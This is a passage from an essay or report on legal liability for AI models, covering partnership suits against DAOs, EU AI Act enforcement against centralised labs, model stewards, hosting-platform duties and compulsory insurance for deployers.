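In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), customers sued after a hacker tricked one of the developers and stole about $55 million. A federal court in California let them argue that the holders of voting tokens were partners in a business. Under ordinary partnership law, each partner can be liable for the whole debt. In *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), another California court allowed a similar claim against three investment firms that had allegedly helped to run the organisation. It dismissed the claim against a fourth firm because the claimant had not shown that the firm did more than invest.

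In *CFTC v. Ooki DAO* (2023), the US commodities regulator also won a case against a DAO itself. The court let the regulator deliver its legal papers through a chat box on the DAO's website and a post in its forum, then ordered the DAO to pay $643,542. These decisions are weaker precedents than they may appear, because Ooki DAO never defended itself in court and the other two rulings settled only that the claims could proceed.

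No court has yet applied this reasoning to a shared training run. Partnership usually requires people to run a business together for profit, so an unpaid volunteer at BigScience would probably not qualify. A peer who supplied computing power to Covenant-72B in exchange for tokens, and had no say in the project, might not qualify either. The few people who hold the keys to Bittensor would be more exposed to liability. This matches responsibility to control fairly well, but claimants have a reason to sue whichever member is rich and easy to find, even if someone else was more at fault.

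### Whether centralised labs are easier to hold to account

A centralised lab has an address, lawyers and money, so the European Commission can demand answers from it and fine it if it breaks the rules. For a provider with a turnover of €20 billion, the fine could reach €600 million. In November 2026, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, which of them affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It could not usefully send those questions to the thousands of people who run modified copies of an open model.

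The companies will still supply the answers. In an open letter that Uuk describes, campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament object that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing and test results. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face from a company blog post.

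Open and closed models also leave different evidence. If the business in the hiring example had used an open model, the applicant's expert could download the same version, submit her application with and without the career break, and compare the rankings. The business would first have to reveal which version it used and what instructions it gave the model. With a closed model, the lab might have changed or retired the version by the time she sued. But the lab might have kept a record of the original exchange, which a court could order it to hand over. A business that runs an open model on its own computers may have kept no record.

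### Stewards, hosts and insurance

One way to close these gaps is to require every published model to have a steward, a named person or organisation that receives reports, keeps the documentation accurate and cooperates with the authorities. BLOOM's model card went uncorrected for years because nobody had that job. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 already does something similar for ordinary software. It gives organisations that support open-source projects over the long term light security duties, such as having a security policy and cooperating with regulators, but exempts them from fines.

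That exemption matters because a volunteer may agree to answer emails, but few would accept unlimited liability for whatever strangers do with a model. Some volunteers also have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as living under a repressive government. A platform could keep a steward's identity confidential unless a court ordered disclosure. It could also require a steward only for models that reach a certain number of downloads, so that a student's first experiment would need no paperwork.

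Chae and colleagues propose that hosting platforms require people to acknowledge a model's safety information before downloading it, and that platforms remove or restrict models that users repeatedly misuse. Requiring acknowledgement would also help establish legal notice, since a user who has clicked to accept a policy cannot easily claim ignorance of it. They concede that the burden of compulsory disclosure often outweighs its benefits, and recommend a short, specific form over an exhaustive one.

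Hosts are well placed to carry such duties because there are few large ones and they can spread the cost over many models. Hugging Face's uneven response to reports about deepfake models suggests that the duties would need to be enforced with penalties, as in Australia. However, a host that fears penalties may delete anything doubtful, including models that researchers have deliberately made unsafe in order to study them. Smaller hosts might close, leaving the market to the company that can afford the most moderators.

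Compulsory insurance would pay victims even if the responsible party had no money. If one project in 1,000 faced a successful claim of €2 million each year, the average cost would be €2,000 per project a year, before the insurer's expenses and profit. A company could easily afford this, but a volunteer who gives a model away would probably stop. Insurers would also struggle to price the risk, because they have few past claims to learn from and one flaw in a popular model could lead to thousands of claims at once.

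It makes more sense to require insurance from the business that deploys the model. That business earns money from the model, knows how it will be used, and can choose a better-documented one to get a lower premium. In the hiring example, the insurer might have refused cover until somebody tested the volunteer's version for bias. This requirement would give careful volunteers a reason to document their work without making them pay to share it. It would not compensate the victims of the man at home, because he would have no policy and no reason to buy one.
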